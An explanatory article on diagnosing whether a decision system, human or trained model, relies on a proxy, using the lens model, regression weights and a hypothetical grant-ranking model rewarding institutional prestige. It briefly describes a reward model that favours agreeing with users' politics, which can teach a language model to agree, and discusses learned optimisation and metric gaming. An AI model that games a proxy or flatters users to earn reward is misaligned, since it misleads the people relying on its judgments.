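# Diagnosing proxy reliance by comparing a decision system's input weights with the true drivers of the outcome

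## What it means for a decision system to rely on a proxy

A decision system is anything that turns inputs into a score, a ranking, an answer or a choice. It can be a trained statistical model or a human judge whom researchers study in the same way. Each system has a target, which is what people intend it to predict or bring about, such as a patient's health or the truth of a research finding. Targets are often slow or expensive to observe, so a system may track a proxy instead. A proxy is a quantity that correlates with the target and can stand in for it, but can also diverge from it. For example, medical spending tends to rise with illness, but a sick person without insurance may spend very little.

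One way to test whether a system relies on a proxy is to estimate how much weight it gives each input and compare those weights with how much each input matters to the target. Psychologists make this comparison in the lens model, a framework for studying human judgement, and it can also be applied to trained models. People use "relies on a proxy" to mean several quite different things, and what a mismatch proves depends on which meaning is intended.

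### A model that ranks grant proposals

In a hypothetical example, a research funder receives more proposals than its reviewers can read, so it trains a model to rank them by how likely their findings are to replicate. After the first round, an analyst notices that the rankings correlate with the fame of the applicants' institutions, and applicants from less famous ones complain that the model rewards prestige.

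The funder is invented, but it resembles a real one. Sandström and Thelwall (2026) report in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* that the funder La Caixa already uses language models to triage proposals. Two experts take a quick look at the lowest-scoring proposals, and those they also judge weak never get a full review. Predicting which findings hold up is a real task too. The Center for Open Science (COS) ran a public competition in which teams built automated systems to predict whether published claims would replicate. In the last round, 61% of the claims the systems rated in their top fifth replicated, compared with 29% of those in the bottom fifth, according to COS's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*.

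Whether a finding holds up is a convenient target because people can check it, which they can't do for proposal quality in general. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) used six language models to score 2,267 British applications. They could compare the scores only with expert opinion, and reviewers' scores for the same proposal correlated at just 0.24.

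In the funder's case, the signal is prestige, the input that people suspect is the proxy. The complaint about it could mean any of four things, ordered here from weakest to strongest.

1. **Correlation.** Proposals from famous institutions tend to score higher.
2. **Dependence.** The score depends on prestige, so that changing the institution and nothing else changes the score.
3. **Excess weight.** The score depends on prestige more than the target warrants.
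4. **Optimisation.** The system optimises prestige, and would pursue it even where prestige and quality part.

### Correlation without dependence

Suppose a model scores 100 proposals, 50 from famous institutions and 50 from others, using only whether the planned study has a large sample. It gives large studies a 70% chance of holding up and small ones 40%. Famous institutions have more money for large studies, so 40 of their 50 proposals have large samples, compared with 20 of the 50 from elsewhere. The average score is then 64% for famous institutions and 52% for the rest. The correlation between fame and score, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two quantities rise and fall together, is about 0.41. But changing only the name of the institution on a proposal would not change its score, because the model uses only sample size.

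Money is the confounder here. A confounder is a variable that affects both the signal and the output, so the two correlate even though the system never uses the signal. Money helps make an institution famous, and it also pays for large samples.

An analyst who has only the past scores will probably run a regression. Its coefficients, called fitted weights, estimate how much the output differs, on average, between cases that differ by one unit in one input and match on the other inputs in the regression. If the analyst regresses the scores on fame alone, the coefficient on fame is 12 points. If the analyst adds sample size, the coefficient on fame drops to zero and the coefficient on sample size is 30. Both regressions describe the past scores correctly, but only the second matches what the model does, and the analyst could run it only because somebody had recorded sample size.

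The surer way to find out whether a system uses an input is to intervene, which means setting the input to a chosen value instead of observing the value it already has. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) explains why observation and intervention can give different results. Selecting proposals that already have a famous letterhead also selects for everything associated with fame, while adding the letterhead by hand removes those associations. Among the funder's 100 proposals, those that arrive with a famous letterhead score 64 on average. When all 100 are given a famous letterhead, the average is 58, and it is also 58 when all are given an obscure one.

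In a similar medical example from Tschantz, a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele correlates with race and also predicts sickle cell anaemia. A model that uses the test will therefore make predictions that correlate with race, but calling the test a proxy for race would be odd because the test has far more to do with the disease.

Researchers sometimes treat a correlation between a model's predictions and a feature as evidence that the model relies on that feature. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely 14,126 papers were to replicate. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, rebuilt the model and found that its predictions correlated at 0.29 with the number of nouns in a paper. They took this and similar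 correlations as a sign that the model learns from language style. It may, since text is its only input, but the same predictions correlated at 0.46 with sample size, which the original team had removed from the training text. If predictions can correlate with a number the model never received, they could also correlate with noun count without the model using it. Editing the nouns and scoring the paper again would be a better test.

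### Dependence that the target warrants

If the model now adds 5 points for a famous institution, the dependence claim is true of it. Its causal weight for fame, meaning how much the output changes when only that input changes, is 5.

This doesn't yet show whether the model is wrong to use prestige. Suppose that, among studies with the same sample size, findings from famous institutions hold up 5 percentage points more often, perhaps because of skilled technicians whom the application form doesn't record. The benchmark weight, meaning the weight an input has in the best available account of the outcome, is then also 5, so the model uses prestige exactly as much as it should if the aim is to predict which findings hold up.

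Audits with identical documents give good evidence of dependence but usually establish nothing more. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, took ten papers from the journal *PNAS* and replaced the authors with invented ones at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities in the same states. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, review every version. Papers with the low-prestige affiliations got lower quality scores in the physical, biological and social sciences alike. Effects on rejection were smaller and mostly not significant after correction for multiple tests.

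Whether that counts as favoring prestige over merit depends on the target. If the task is to grade the manuscript, identical manuscripts should get the same grade, so the benchmark weight of the affiliation is zero. If the task is to predict whether the findings hold up, the affiliation might carry information that the text lacks, but the audit did not measure how much.

The size of a causal weight also depends on which output an auditor looks at. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) compared ratings of the same papers under high-status and lower-status affiliations, and found that every model it tested favoured the high-status versions. For Ministral 8B, the high-status version won 4.3% of comparisons on the model's stated rating, but 68.6% on a finer-grained "soft" rating.

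Measuring causal weight in this sense means holding the rest of the proposal fixed. Moving the researcher to a famous institution could change the proposal too, because the new employer may pay for a larger sample, which can raise the score even if the model never uses the letterhead. Tschantz calls the first effect influence and the second total effect. He also shows that influence can exist without correlation. If famous institutions happened to submit weaker plans, a bonus for fame could offset the difference and give famous and other institutions the same average score. The four claims therefore rise in strength, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones, since a score can depend on fame without correlating with it.

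### More weight than the target warrants

If the bonus for prestige rises to 15 points while the true drivers of the outcome stay the same, the model gives prestige three times its benchmark weight. This could easily happen if the funder had trained the model on the decisions of past panels who were impressed by famous names.

| Model's bonus for fame | Gap in average scores | Fitted weight of fame (sample size included) | Causal weight of fame | Benchmark weight of fame |
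|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 17 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 27 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

Even the model that doesn't use fame shows a gap of 12 points, and its weight on fame is slightly too low by the benchmark. The fitted and causal weights agree in every row only because the invented formula is simple and the regression leaves nothing out.

Real benchmark weights are harder to obtain. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents re-estimate the main claims of 324 finance papers under a large range of defensible analysis choices, then tested which characteristics of a paper were associated with robust results. When they considered author affiliation alone, papers with an author at a top-20 institution had a median test statistic across the alternative analyses that was 0.40 higher. When they controlled for the paper's other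 characteristics, including the strength of the published result and whether the paper's data or code could be found, the difference shrank to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant. That looks like confounding, but the second estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes the original 0.40.

The funder also couldn't simply copy the smaller number, because the strength of the published result is unknown when the study is still a proposal. A model without that input may have good reason to give prestige some of the weight that input would have had, so a benchmark must list the inputs available to the system. For psychology, Wu and colleagues found that a university's prestige was unrelated to replicability. But their replicability scores came from a model, and any errors in that model would carry over to a benchmark based on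 them.

Weights also need a common scale before they can be compared. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the journals and institutions attached to fictitious candidates and estimated that journal prestige carried 5.7 times the weight of institutional prestige. The journals were *Nature* and a peripheral open-access outlet, which is about as wide a contrast as possible, and a narrower one could well give a smaller ratio. Using a single weight per input is also a simplification, because the effect of a *Nature* paper varied with the candidate, adding 1.7 points for someone from MIT and 2.1 for someone from the low-prestige university.

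Excess weight on an input is easiest to establish when the test is designed so that the input's correct weight is zero. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and on maths problems, which benefit from running code. They put an irrelevant tag on all the factual questions, then tested the agent on maths problems, each with and without the tag. On a set of school-level problems, the agent searched the web in 0.9% of cases without the tag and in 40.1% with it. Accuracy hardly changed, from 84.4% to 83.0%, so anyone who checked only the final answers would have missed the problem.

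### Optimising prestige

The funder's model with the 15-point bonus overweights prestige, but it still ranks by sample size when prestige and sample size favor different studies. For example, it gives 70 points to a large study from an unknown university and 55 to a small study from a famous one.

The system might also suggest one revision to each proposal. A small study from an unknown university could enlarge its sample, or it could sign up a famous institution as a partner in name only. The larger sample raises the study's chance of holding up from 40% to 70%. The nominal partner doesn't change that chance, because the institution's skilled technicians stay where they are. A system that picks the revision with the largest gain under the 15-point formula will choose the larger sample, which adds 30 points compared with 15 for the partner, whereas a system that optimises prestige will choose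 the partner.

Such a choice also ruins the proxy for everyone else. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this metric manipulation in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Someone sets the measure directly without affecting the goal, and the correlation that made the measure useful disappears. Once nominal partners are common, a funder can learn very little from a famous name on a proposal.

Choosing the partner does not show that a system is an optimiser, because a simple sum with a 40-point bonus for fame would make the same choice. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without optimising for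 anything. Because a weight summarises behaviour rather than internal structure, testing for optimisation in this sense requires other evidence. Some researchers doubt that there is a fact to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness only reflects how well a formal model fits the system.

### Why the remedy depends on the claim

If the applicants object only to a correlation between scores and institutions, the model doesn't need to be fixed. If it uses only sample size, deleting the institution from the form wouldn't change any score. The funder may still dislike sending most of its money to rich universities, but then it wants something other than findings that hold up, and it should include that goal in the target.

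If the score depends on prestige and the funder decides that prestige should play no part, the funder can remove that input. This can work. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities from reviewers lowered acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. Removing the input can also fail without anyone noticing. Before Howell and colleagues ran their own experiment, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who had written six of the ten papers after the names had been removed, and the researchers had to alter titles and abstracts to prevent this.

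Other inputs can also stand in for one that has been removed. If the funder retrains its model on real outcomes without the institution field, the weight on sample size rises from 30 to about 32, because the model now also uses a large sample as a sign of a famous institution. Removing an input also discards useful information when some of the dependence on it was warranted. *Mitigating Consequences of Prestige in Citations of Publications* (2024), which predicts citations without prestige-related factors, acknowledges that dropping these factors also drops influences other than prestige.

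When a decision system gives a factor too much weight, the remedy is to reduce that weight. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made a similar change for its human reviewers, starting with applications due from January 25, 2025. NIH's *Simplifying Review of Research Project Grant Applications* lists reducing reputational bias among the aims. Reviewers still consider the investigator and the institution, but they now judge these only as sufficient for the project or not, while they score the importance of the research and its rigour from 1 to 9, according to CAIRIBU's guide for urology researchers, *NIH Simplified Review Framework* (2025). A strong reputation can no longer earn extra points on a separate scale, although reviewers still take all of these factors into account in the overall score.

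If a system optimises prestige, turning down one weight is unlikely to be enough, because the system can look for other ways to gain prestige. The training objective needs to change instead. Yang and colleagues changed their agent's objective, although they had shown only that it gave the tag too much weight. They reduced its reward for each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary, and web searches on the tagged maths problems fell from 40.1% to 0.2%. Retraining was the practical way to reweight the tag, since a large neural network has no single coefficient for it that an engineer could edit.

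The objective can itself be a learned decision system. For example, developers train a reward model to score responses as people would, then use it to train or evaluate language models. If the reward model gives extra points for agreeing with the user's politics, a language model trained on its scores can learn to agree.

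## The lens model and the argument built on it

The lens model, which is much older than reward models, comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied perception. People don't see an object's distance directly, so they infer it from signs such as how clear the object looks and how large an image it casts on the retina. Any of these signs can mislead. Brunswik called them cues and drew them as a lens between the object and the observer. *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, traces the lens image to his colleague Fritz Heider.

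### Hammond's clinicians

In 1955 Kenneth Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, extended the model from perception to clinical judgment. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe the study he used. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from the Rorschach inkblot test. The patients had also taken an IQ test, so the estimates could be compared with their scores. Hammond took the four Rorschach cues that best predicted IQ and used them in a regression to predict the patients' IQ scores. He then used the same cues in a separate regression for each clinician to predict that clinician's estimates.

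The regressions on the clinicians' estimates give fitted weights. The regression on IQ gives benchmark weights, provided the four cues are the best available account of IQ. Lens model researchers also describe each cue by two simple correlations. Its ecological validity is its correlation with the outcome, and its utilisation is its correlation with the judgment. Achievement is their term for the correlation between the judgment and the outcome.

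The median clinician's achievement was 0.470, close to the 0.479 reached by the regression on the four cues. This small gap hid errors in how some clinicians weighted the cues. The individual regressions showed that some relied on invalid cues and others neglected valid ones.

These regressions described the clinicians well. Hammond fitted each clinician's weights on 39 patients and used them to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85. The clinicians could not state accurately how much weight they gave each cue, so asking them would have been less reliable.

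Fitting weights to a judge's decisions in this way became known as policy capturing. Dhami and Ayton, for example, sent 81 British judges 41 invented bail cases that differed in cues such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. Seven of the cases were duplicates, included to check whether a judge would decide the same case the same way twice. Because the defendants were invented, there were no outcomes, such as absconding, to compare with the decisions. The study could therefore show that a judge gave weight to community ties, but not whether that weight was too large. According to Dhami and Mumpower, this one-sided design is the most widely used version of the lens model.

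### The lens model equation

When there is an outcome, an equation connects the judge's accuracy to the two sets of weights. Hammond and his colleagues published it in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker simplified it the same year.

The derivation is short. Rescale both the outcome and the judgment to a variance of 1, and regress each on the same cues. This splits the outcome into a part that the cues predict and a remainder, and it splits the judgment likewise. Least-squares regression leaves a remainder that correlates with none of the cues. The remainder of the outcome therefore cannot correlate with the predicted part of the judgment, which is just a weighted sum of cues, and the same holds the other way round. So the two predicted parts can covary with each other, and the two remainders can covary with each other, but nothing else can. Writing each covariance as a correlation times two standard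 deviations gives

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Here r_a is achievement. R_e is the correlation between the outcome and its predicted part, so it measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues. If C is zero, no judge's achievement can exceed R_e, even with the best weights.

R_s is the same quantity for the judge, measuring how closely the judgments follow the judge's own fitted rule. Psychologists read a low R_s as inconsistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. A trained model that always gives the same score to the same proposal can still have an R_s below 1, because it may combine the inputs non-linearly or use inputs the analyst left out.

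G, the matching index, is the correlation between the judgments predicted from the cues and the outcomes predicted from the same cues. It equals 1 when the judge's weights are proportional to the outcome's weights. If the cues are uncorrelated and on the same scale, G is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights.

C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive when the judgments and the outcome are both related to something the regressions miss, such as an unlisted cue. For example, when Hammond's clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test, their median achievement rose to 0.64. The four cues allow only 0.479, so the extra accuracy must have come from outside them.

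### Wrong weights with a high matching index

Suppose a funder's proposals differ in merit, m, and in the prestige of the applicant's institution, p, both rescaled to a variance of 1. The success of the research is 0.8m plus noise with a variance of 0.36, and prestige contributes nothing. A reviewer scores each proposal at 0.4m + 0.6p plus noise with a variance of 0.48. This noise is unrelated to the noise in the outcome, so C is zero.

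If merit and prestige are uncorrelated, R_e is 0.8 and R_s is √(0.4² + 0.6²), or 0.72. The predicted outcome depends only on merit, so G is the correlation between merit and 0.4m + 0.6p, which is 0.4 divided by 0.72, or 0.55. Achievement is 0.55 × 0.8 × 0.72, or 0.32.

Now suppose that the best researchers mostly work at famous institutions, so that merit and prestige correlate at 0.9. The reviewer's formula stays the same, but the 0.6 weight on prestige now has much the same effect as a weight on merit, and G becomes (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) divided by 0.98, or 0.96.

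| Correlation of merit and prestige | Reviewer's noise variance | G | R_s | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.048 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

The last row assumes that the reviewer's noise shrinks so that the total variance of the scores stays at 1. Either way, achievement about doubles even though the weights are as wrong as before. Even a reviewer who ignored merit and scored proposals on prestige alone would have a G of 0.90.

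When cues are strongly correlated, training that rewards accuracy also does very little to correct the weights. With uncorrelated cues, correcting the weights would raise the reviewer's achievement by about 80% at the same consistency, but with cues that correlate at 0.9 the gain would be only about 4%. The error does more harm once something breaks the correlation, for example when weak applicants start signing up famous institutions as partners in name only. G then falls back towards 0.55, although the reviewer scores exactly as before.

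Lens model researchers know this problem. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015) point out in *Error Parsing* that correlations among the cues can affect G more than the judge's weights do. They also object that correlations don't measure the size of an error. For example, a reviewer who used 1.6m where the outcome follows 0.8m would have a G of 1, even though the reviewer's scores would spread twice as widely as the evidence justifies.

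Hall and Oppenheimer therefore measured misweighting as the average absolute gap between the two regressions' predictions, in the units of the outcome. They had 109 people predict how many runs a baseball pitcher would allow, once from the two most valid cues and once with the pitcher's strikeouts added. Strikeouts correlated at only −0.03 with runs in this sample, but the misweighting error grew from 1.48 to 2.72 runs when they were added. The corresponding correlational measure, 1 − G², rose only from 0.11 to 0.17. Total error fell slightly, from 1.95 to 1.83 runs, which is possible because errors from different sources can cancel.

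### Which number counts as the weight

Correlated cues also make the weights themselves ambiguous. Researchers have used several indices of how important a cue is to a judge, and these are guaranteed to agree only when the cues are uncorrelated. For the reviewer in the example, with the noise variance kept at 0.48, the indices have these values:

| Index of the reviewer's reliance | Uncorrelated: merit / prestige | Correlated at 0.9: merit / prestige |
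|---|---|---|
| Raw regression weight | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
| Standardised weight (in standard deviations of the score) | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.33 / 0.50 |
| Simple correlation with the score | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.80 |
| Semipartial correlation (using only the part of a cue that the other cue doesn't predict) | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.22 |

*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) argues for using the raw weight because it is the expected change in the rating per unit of the cue and should not depend on how the cues correlate. The study captured the policies of 14 people under three patterns of cue correlation. The raw weights did not change significantly across the patterns, while the other three indices did. With 14 people, the lack of a significant change is fairly weak evidence that the raw weights stayed the same, but the argument for them doesn't rest on the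 experiment alone.

Whether an analyst compares correlations or raw weights can determine whether they find reliance on a proxy. In the correlated case, prestige has an ecological validity of 0.72 because it is correlated with merit, which has a validity of 0.80. The reviewer's judgments have simple correlations of 0.80 with prestige and 0.79 with merit, so an analyst comparing correlations would conclude that the reviewer's use of the cues closely matches the outcome. Comparing raw weights would instead reveal that the reviewer gives prestige a weight of 0.6, although its weight in the outcome is zero.

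Raw weights depend on units, so they still need a common scale. The scale should come from one fixed set of cases and apply to both regressions, or the comparison will again vary with the sample.

### What five decades of studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled lens model studies from 1954 to 2006, covering 259 task environments from 78 papers. Mean achievement was 0.55, and the averages for the separate terms were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and 0.05 for C. The published version (2008) covers 249 task environments from 86 papers and reports almost the same mean achievement, 0.56.

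People therefore match their environments fairly well on average, and good judges differ from poor ones mainly in how well they match. Across environments, achievement correlated at 0.77 with G and at 0.40 with the predictability of the outcome. Matching was worse in complicated tasks. G averaged 0.71 in tasks with more than three cues and 0.88 in tasks with fewer. But since G can be high even when the weights are wrong, an average G of 0.81 does not show that people's weights were mostly right.

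Achievement also varies widely around these averages. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, list values from 0.98 for students forecasting sales to about zero for pathologists whose gradings of Hodgkin's disease did not correlate with how long the patients lived. They criticise earlier meta-analyses for not correcting for measurement error. If a test measures intelligence badly, for example, even a perfect judge of intelligence will seem to make mistakes. Their own corrections raised the values of the lens model terms.

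A side result applies to models trained to imitate people. In bootstrapping, researchers replace a judge with a regression fitted to that judge's past decisions. The regression has the judge's weights but none of the inconsistency, so its expected accuracy is G·R_e. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, this averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also found that the models beat the judges. In the grant example with uncorrelated cues, the reviewer's achievement is 0.32 and a bootstrapped copy would reach 0.44. The funder would see this improvement even though the copy would still put a weight of 0.6 on prestige.

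### Two lenses inside a language model

A researcher studying a clinician sees only the cues and the answer, but one studying a language model can also examine what happens in between. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) divides the model's side of the lens in two. The first lens, encoding, turns the cues in a text into an internal representation, and the second, readout, turns that representation into an answer.

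Laubrock asked six open-weight language models whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a human or an AI. He compared each model's base version, which has only learned to predict text, with the version after post-training, the further training that makes a model into an assistant. To measure encoding, he trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's internal states. To measure the whole process, he used the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers. He scored both on d′, a measure of sensitivity that is 0 for chance and negative when the judge orders the texts the wrong way round.

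The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The models' answers often scored near or below zero. After post-training, for instance, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by an average of 0.34 across the six model families, although the drop was slight in two of them.

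To find out which properties of the text the answers depended on, Laubrock applied the lens model equation to the chat messages, with 34 of these properties as cues. For four of the post-trained models, G was between −0.49 and −0.61, which means they weighted the cues in roughly the opposite direction to their validity. Most of them treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI, but in this collection the AI messages were more verbal and varied. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing from the formal prose of earlier assistants.

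The same analysis of hotel reviews includes an even clearer case of excess weight. After post-training, the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, though length and detail barely correlated with truthfulness (0.03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue.

Post-training can also repair a readout. Laubrock had the models judge negated statements, such as the claim that an Indian city is not in China. Probes recovered the truth perfectly from every base model, but the answers of the Apertus 1.5 8B base model had a d′ of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, its d′ reached the maximum of 4.54. The d′ of OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.80 to 3.36 at the same stage. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of these two models and found thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether an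 AI had written a text. That fits the idea that post-training improves a readout when the training data include valid examples, though two data sets can't establish this.

A probe shows that information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it. Laubrock therefore also moved internal states from one version of a model into the other while the receiving version processed a prompt. From the middle layers onward, the states at the positions after the text carried the change from training, while the states of the text itself did not. In earlier layers, the text's own states sometimes carried part of the change, and for negated statements in OLMo 2 they carried most of it. So training mainly changed readout, but it also changed encoding.

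A fitted weight reflects both encoding and readout, so a weight of zero on a valid cue could mean that the system never picked up the cue or that it picked it up and disregarded it. More or better inputs could help in the first case but would do little in the second.

### Identifying a cue and acting on it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, make a similar distinction without examining the models' internals. In their 500 invented scenarios, sources disagree about a fact. In the central test, trusted checks have confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports and four of the other's eight. The researchers ask a model which source has the better record. In a separate request, they ask which version of the fact the evidence supports, then swap the two records and ask again. If the model bases its choice on the records, the choice should change when they are swapped.

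Of the 13 models, several identified the better record almost perfectly and yet differed completely in what they did with it.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices when the records were swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

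Because the researchers changed the records themselves, these figures are causal weights. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for cases that nobody has verified, so the figures have no official benchmark, but one is easy to work out for this test. If the sources are right as often as their records suggest and exactly one of them is right this time, the odds favour the better one by 7 to 1. To be right as often as possible, a model should therefore always choose the better source when everything else is equal, which would move its choices by 100 points. By that standard, most of the models gave the source's record too little weight.

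Some of them gave weight to the order of the reports instead. Changing which report came first moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points in favour of the later report, even with the time of the reported event controlled. The order of two reports in a prompt has no bearing on which is true, so its benchmark weight is zero.

The weights also shifted easily when the prompt changed. When the researchers restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping records in Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts in a structured record made little difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence brought the effect to 64.4 points. Throughout, the model correctly answered every question that a trusted record settled. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed its use of source records under any of these treatments. A weight measured with one prompt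 may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this.

### The argument from mismatched weights

The lens model can be used to argue that a system optimises a proxy. The system could be the funder's model, with prestige as the proxy, or a reward model that rewards agreement with the user's politics more than human preferences would justify. The argument has four premises.

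- **P1.** The fitted weights show what the system responds to.
- **P2.** The benchmark weights describe the intended target.
- **P3.** A system that pursued the target well would weight its inputs as the benchmark does.
- **P4.** If the system gives a signal more weight than the benchmark does, the best explanation is that the system optimises that signal.

The conclusion is that a system with excess weight on prestige optimises prestige. P1 and P2 interpret two sets of regression coefficients as claims about the system and its target. Under P3, a difference between the two is a fault, and P4 gives the cause of that fault. Someone can accept P1 to P3 without P4 and draw only the weaker conclusion that the system overweights prestige.

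For P1 to hold, the weights must predict what happens when an input changes, but they don't have to mirror how the judgment is made. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, stress that people judge "as if" they were adding up weighted cues. With more than about three cues, people often use shortcuts, such as going by the best cue that separates the options. A regression can predict such a person's judgments well without describing how the person makes them. Hammond later regretted relying so heavily on regression.

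P2 needs a benchmark that fits the cases at hand. In another experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles. Its d′ reached 2.18 on the newspaper segments from his main study but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages, because the features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chat. The model had learned the right weights for news, but those weights look reversed when the benchmark is based on chat messages.

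The grant reviewer with a G of 0.96 is a difficult case for P3. When prestige and merit nearly always go together, a system can serve the target almost perfectly even if its weights are far from the benchmark. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence about how well the system has done so far, and stronger evidence about how it will do once prestige and merit no longer go together.

P4 goes beyond anything in the lens model tradition. Psychologists call G a measure of knowledge, and they assumed that a clinician who relied on an invalid cue was mistaken about the cue, not trying to maximise it. The language models that rated long hotel reviews as trustworthy also look mistaken, and it would be odd to say that they were optimising for length.

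One way to tell a mistake from a different aim is to give the system correct information and see whether its weights change. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the most effective feedback for people was information about the task itself, such as how the cues relate to the outcome. When Laubrock put 16 correctly labelled texts into the prompt, sensitivity improved reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages, although the post-trained models still did worse than their base versions. That looks like ignorance that examples can partly correct. If the funder's model still gave a bonus for fame after seeing many cases in which fame made no difference, ignorance would be a less convincing explanation, though a system that learns poorly from examples would behave the same way.

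## Why weights fitted to past outputs can mislead

P1, the premise that fitted weights show what a system responds to, assumes that fitted weights match causal weights. They do if the analyst has recorded every input the system uses, measured each one accurately and modeled its effect with the right kind of curve. The sample also must not have been selected in a way that correlates the signal with inputs the analyst lacks. Someone who has only past outputs can rarely be sure that all these conditions hold.

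### When an input is missing

Suppose a system's output is y = a·p + b·m, where p and m are again prestige and merit, and a and b are their causal weights. An analyst who has no record of merit regresses y on p alone. To see what happens, split merit into a part that prestige predicts and a remainder, m = δ·p + r, where r does not correlate with p. Substituting this into the system's formula gives

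y = (a + b·δ)·p + b·r

The fitted weight of prestige is therefore a + b·δ instead of a. The extra term is omitted-variable bias, where b is the causal weight of the missing input and δ is the amount by which that input rises with each unit of prestige. In the funder's example, this bias explains the 12 points that fame got when the analyst left out sample size. A large sample was worth 30 points and was 40 percentage points more common among famous institutions' proposals, and 30 × 0.4 = 12. The formula still holds when the regression includes controls, but δ is then measured among cases that match on those controls.

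In the examples that follow, merit and prestige each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6, so δ is also 0.6. If a system outputs only merit, its causal weight for prestige is zero. But its output still correlates with prestige at 0.6, so regressing the output on prestige alone gives prestige a weight of 0.6.

The usual answer is to control for merit, but the analyst seldom has merit itself. More likely there are reviewers' grades, which equal merit plus random error. If the error has a variance of 1, half the variation in the grades is noise. The regression weights of the grades (β_g) and of prestige (β_p) then solve

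2·β_g + 0.6·β_p = 1
0.6·β_g + β_p = 0.6

where the left side holds the variances and the covariance of the two inputs, and the right side holds their covariances with the output. The solution is about 0.39 for the grades and 0.37 for prestige. The two look almost equally important, although the system ignores prestige. Prestige gets its weight because it carries information about the part of merit that the grades miss. A larger sample won't help, since it only makes the analyst more confident of the wrong number. Better grades do help, but slowly. With an error variance of 0.25, prestige still gets 0.17.

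The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a designer wants to offset the advantages of famous applicants and builds a system that outputs m − 0.6p. Its correlation with prestige is exactly zero, because the bias of 0.6 cancels the causal weight of −0.6. Its correlation with merit is 0.8, so it looks like a good judge of merit with no connection to prestige. Yet of two proposals with equal merit, it marks down the one from the more famous institution. (Suppressor variables, which matter for prediction, produce a related pattern.)

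| System's output | Inputs in the regression | Fitted weight of prestige | Fitted weight of merit or grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | prestige | 0.60 | not included |
| m | prestige, exact merit | 0 | 1 |
| m | prestige, grades with error variance 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| m | prestige, grades with error variance 1 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| m − 0.6p | prestige | 0 | not included |
| m − 0.6p | prestige, grades with error variance 1 | −0.23 | 0.39 |
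| m − 0.6p | prestige, exact merit | −0.60 | 1 |

### Wrong curves, collinear inputs and filtered samples

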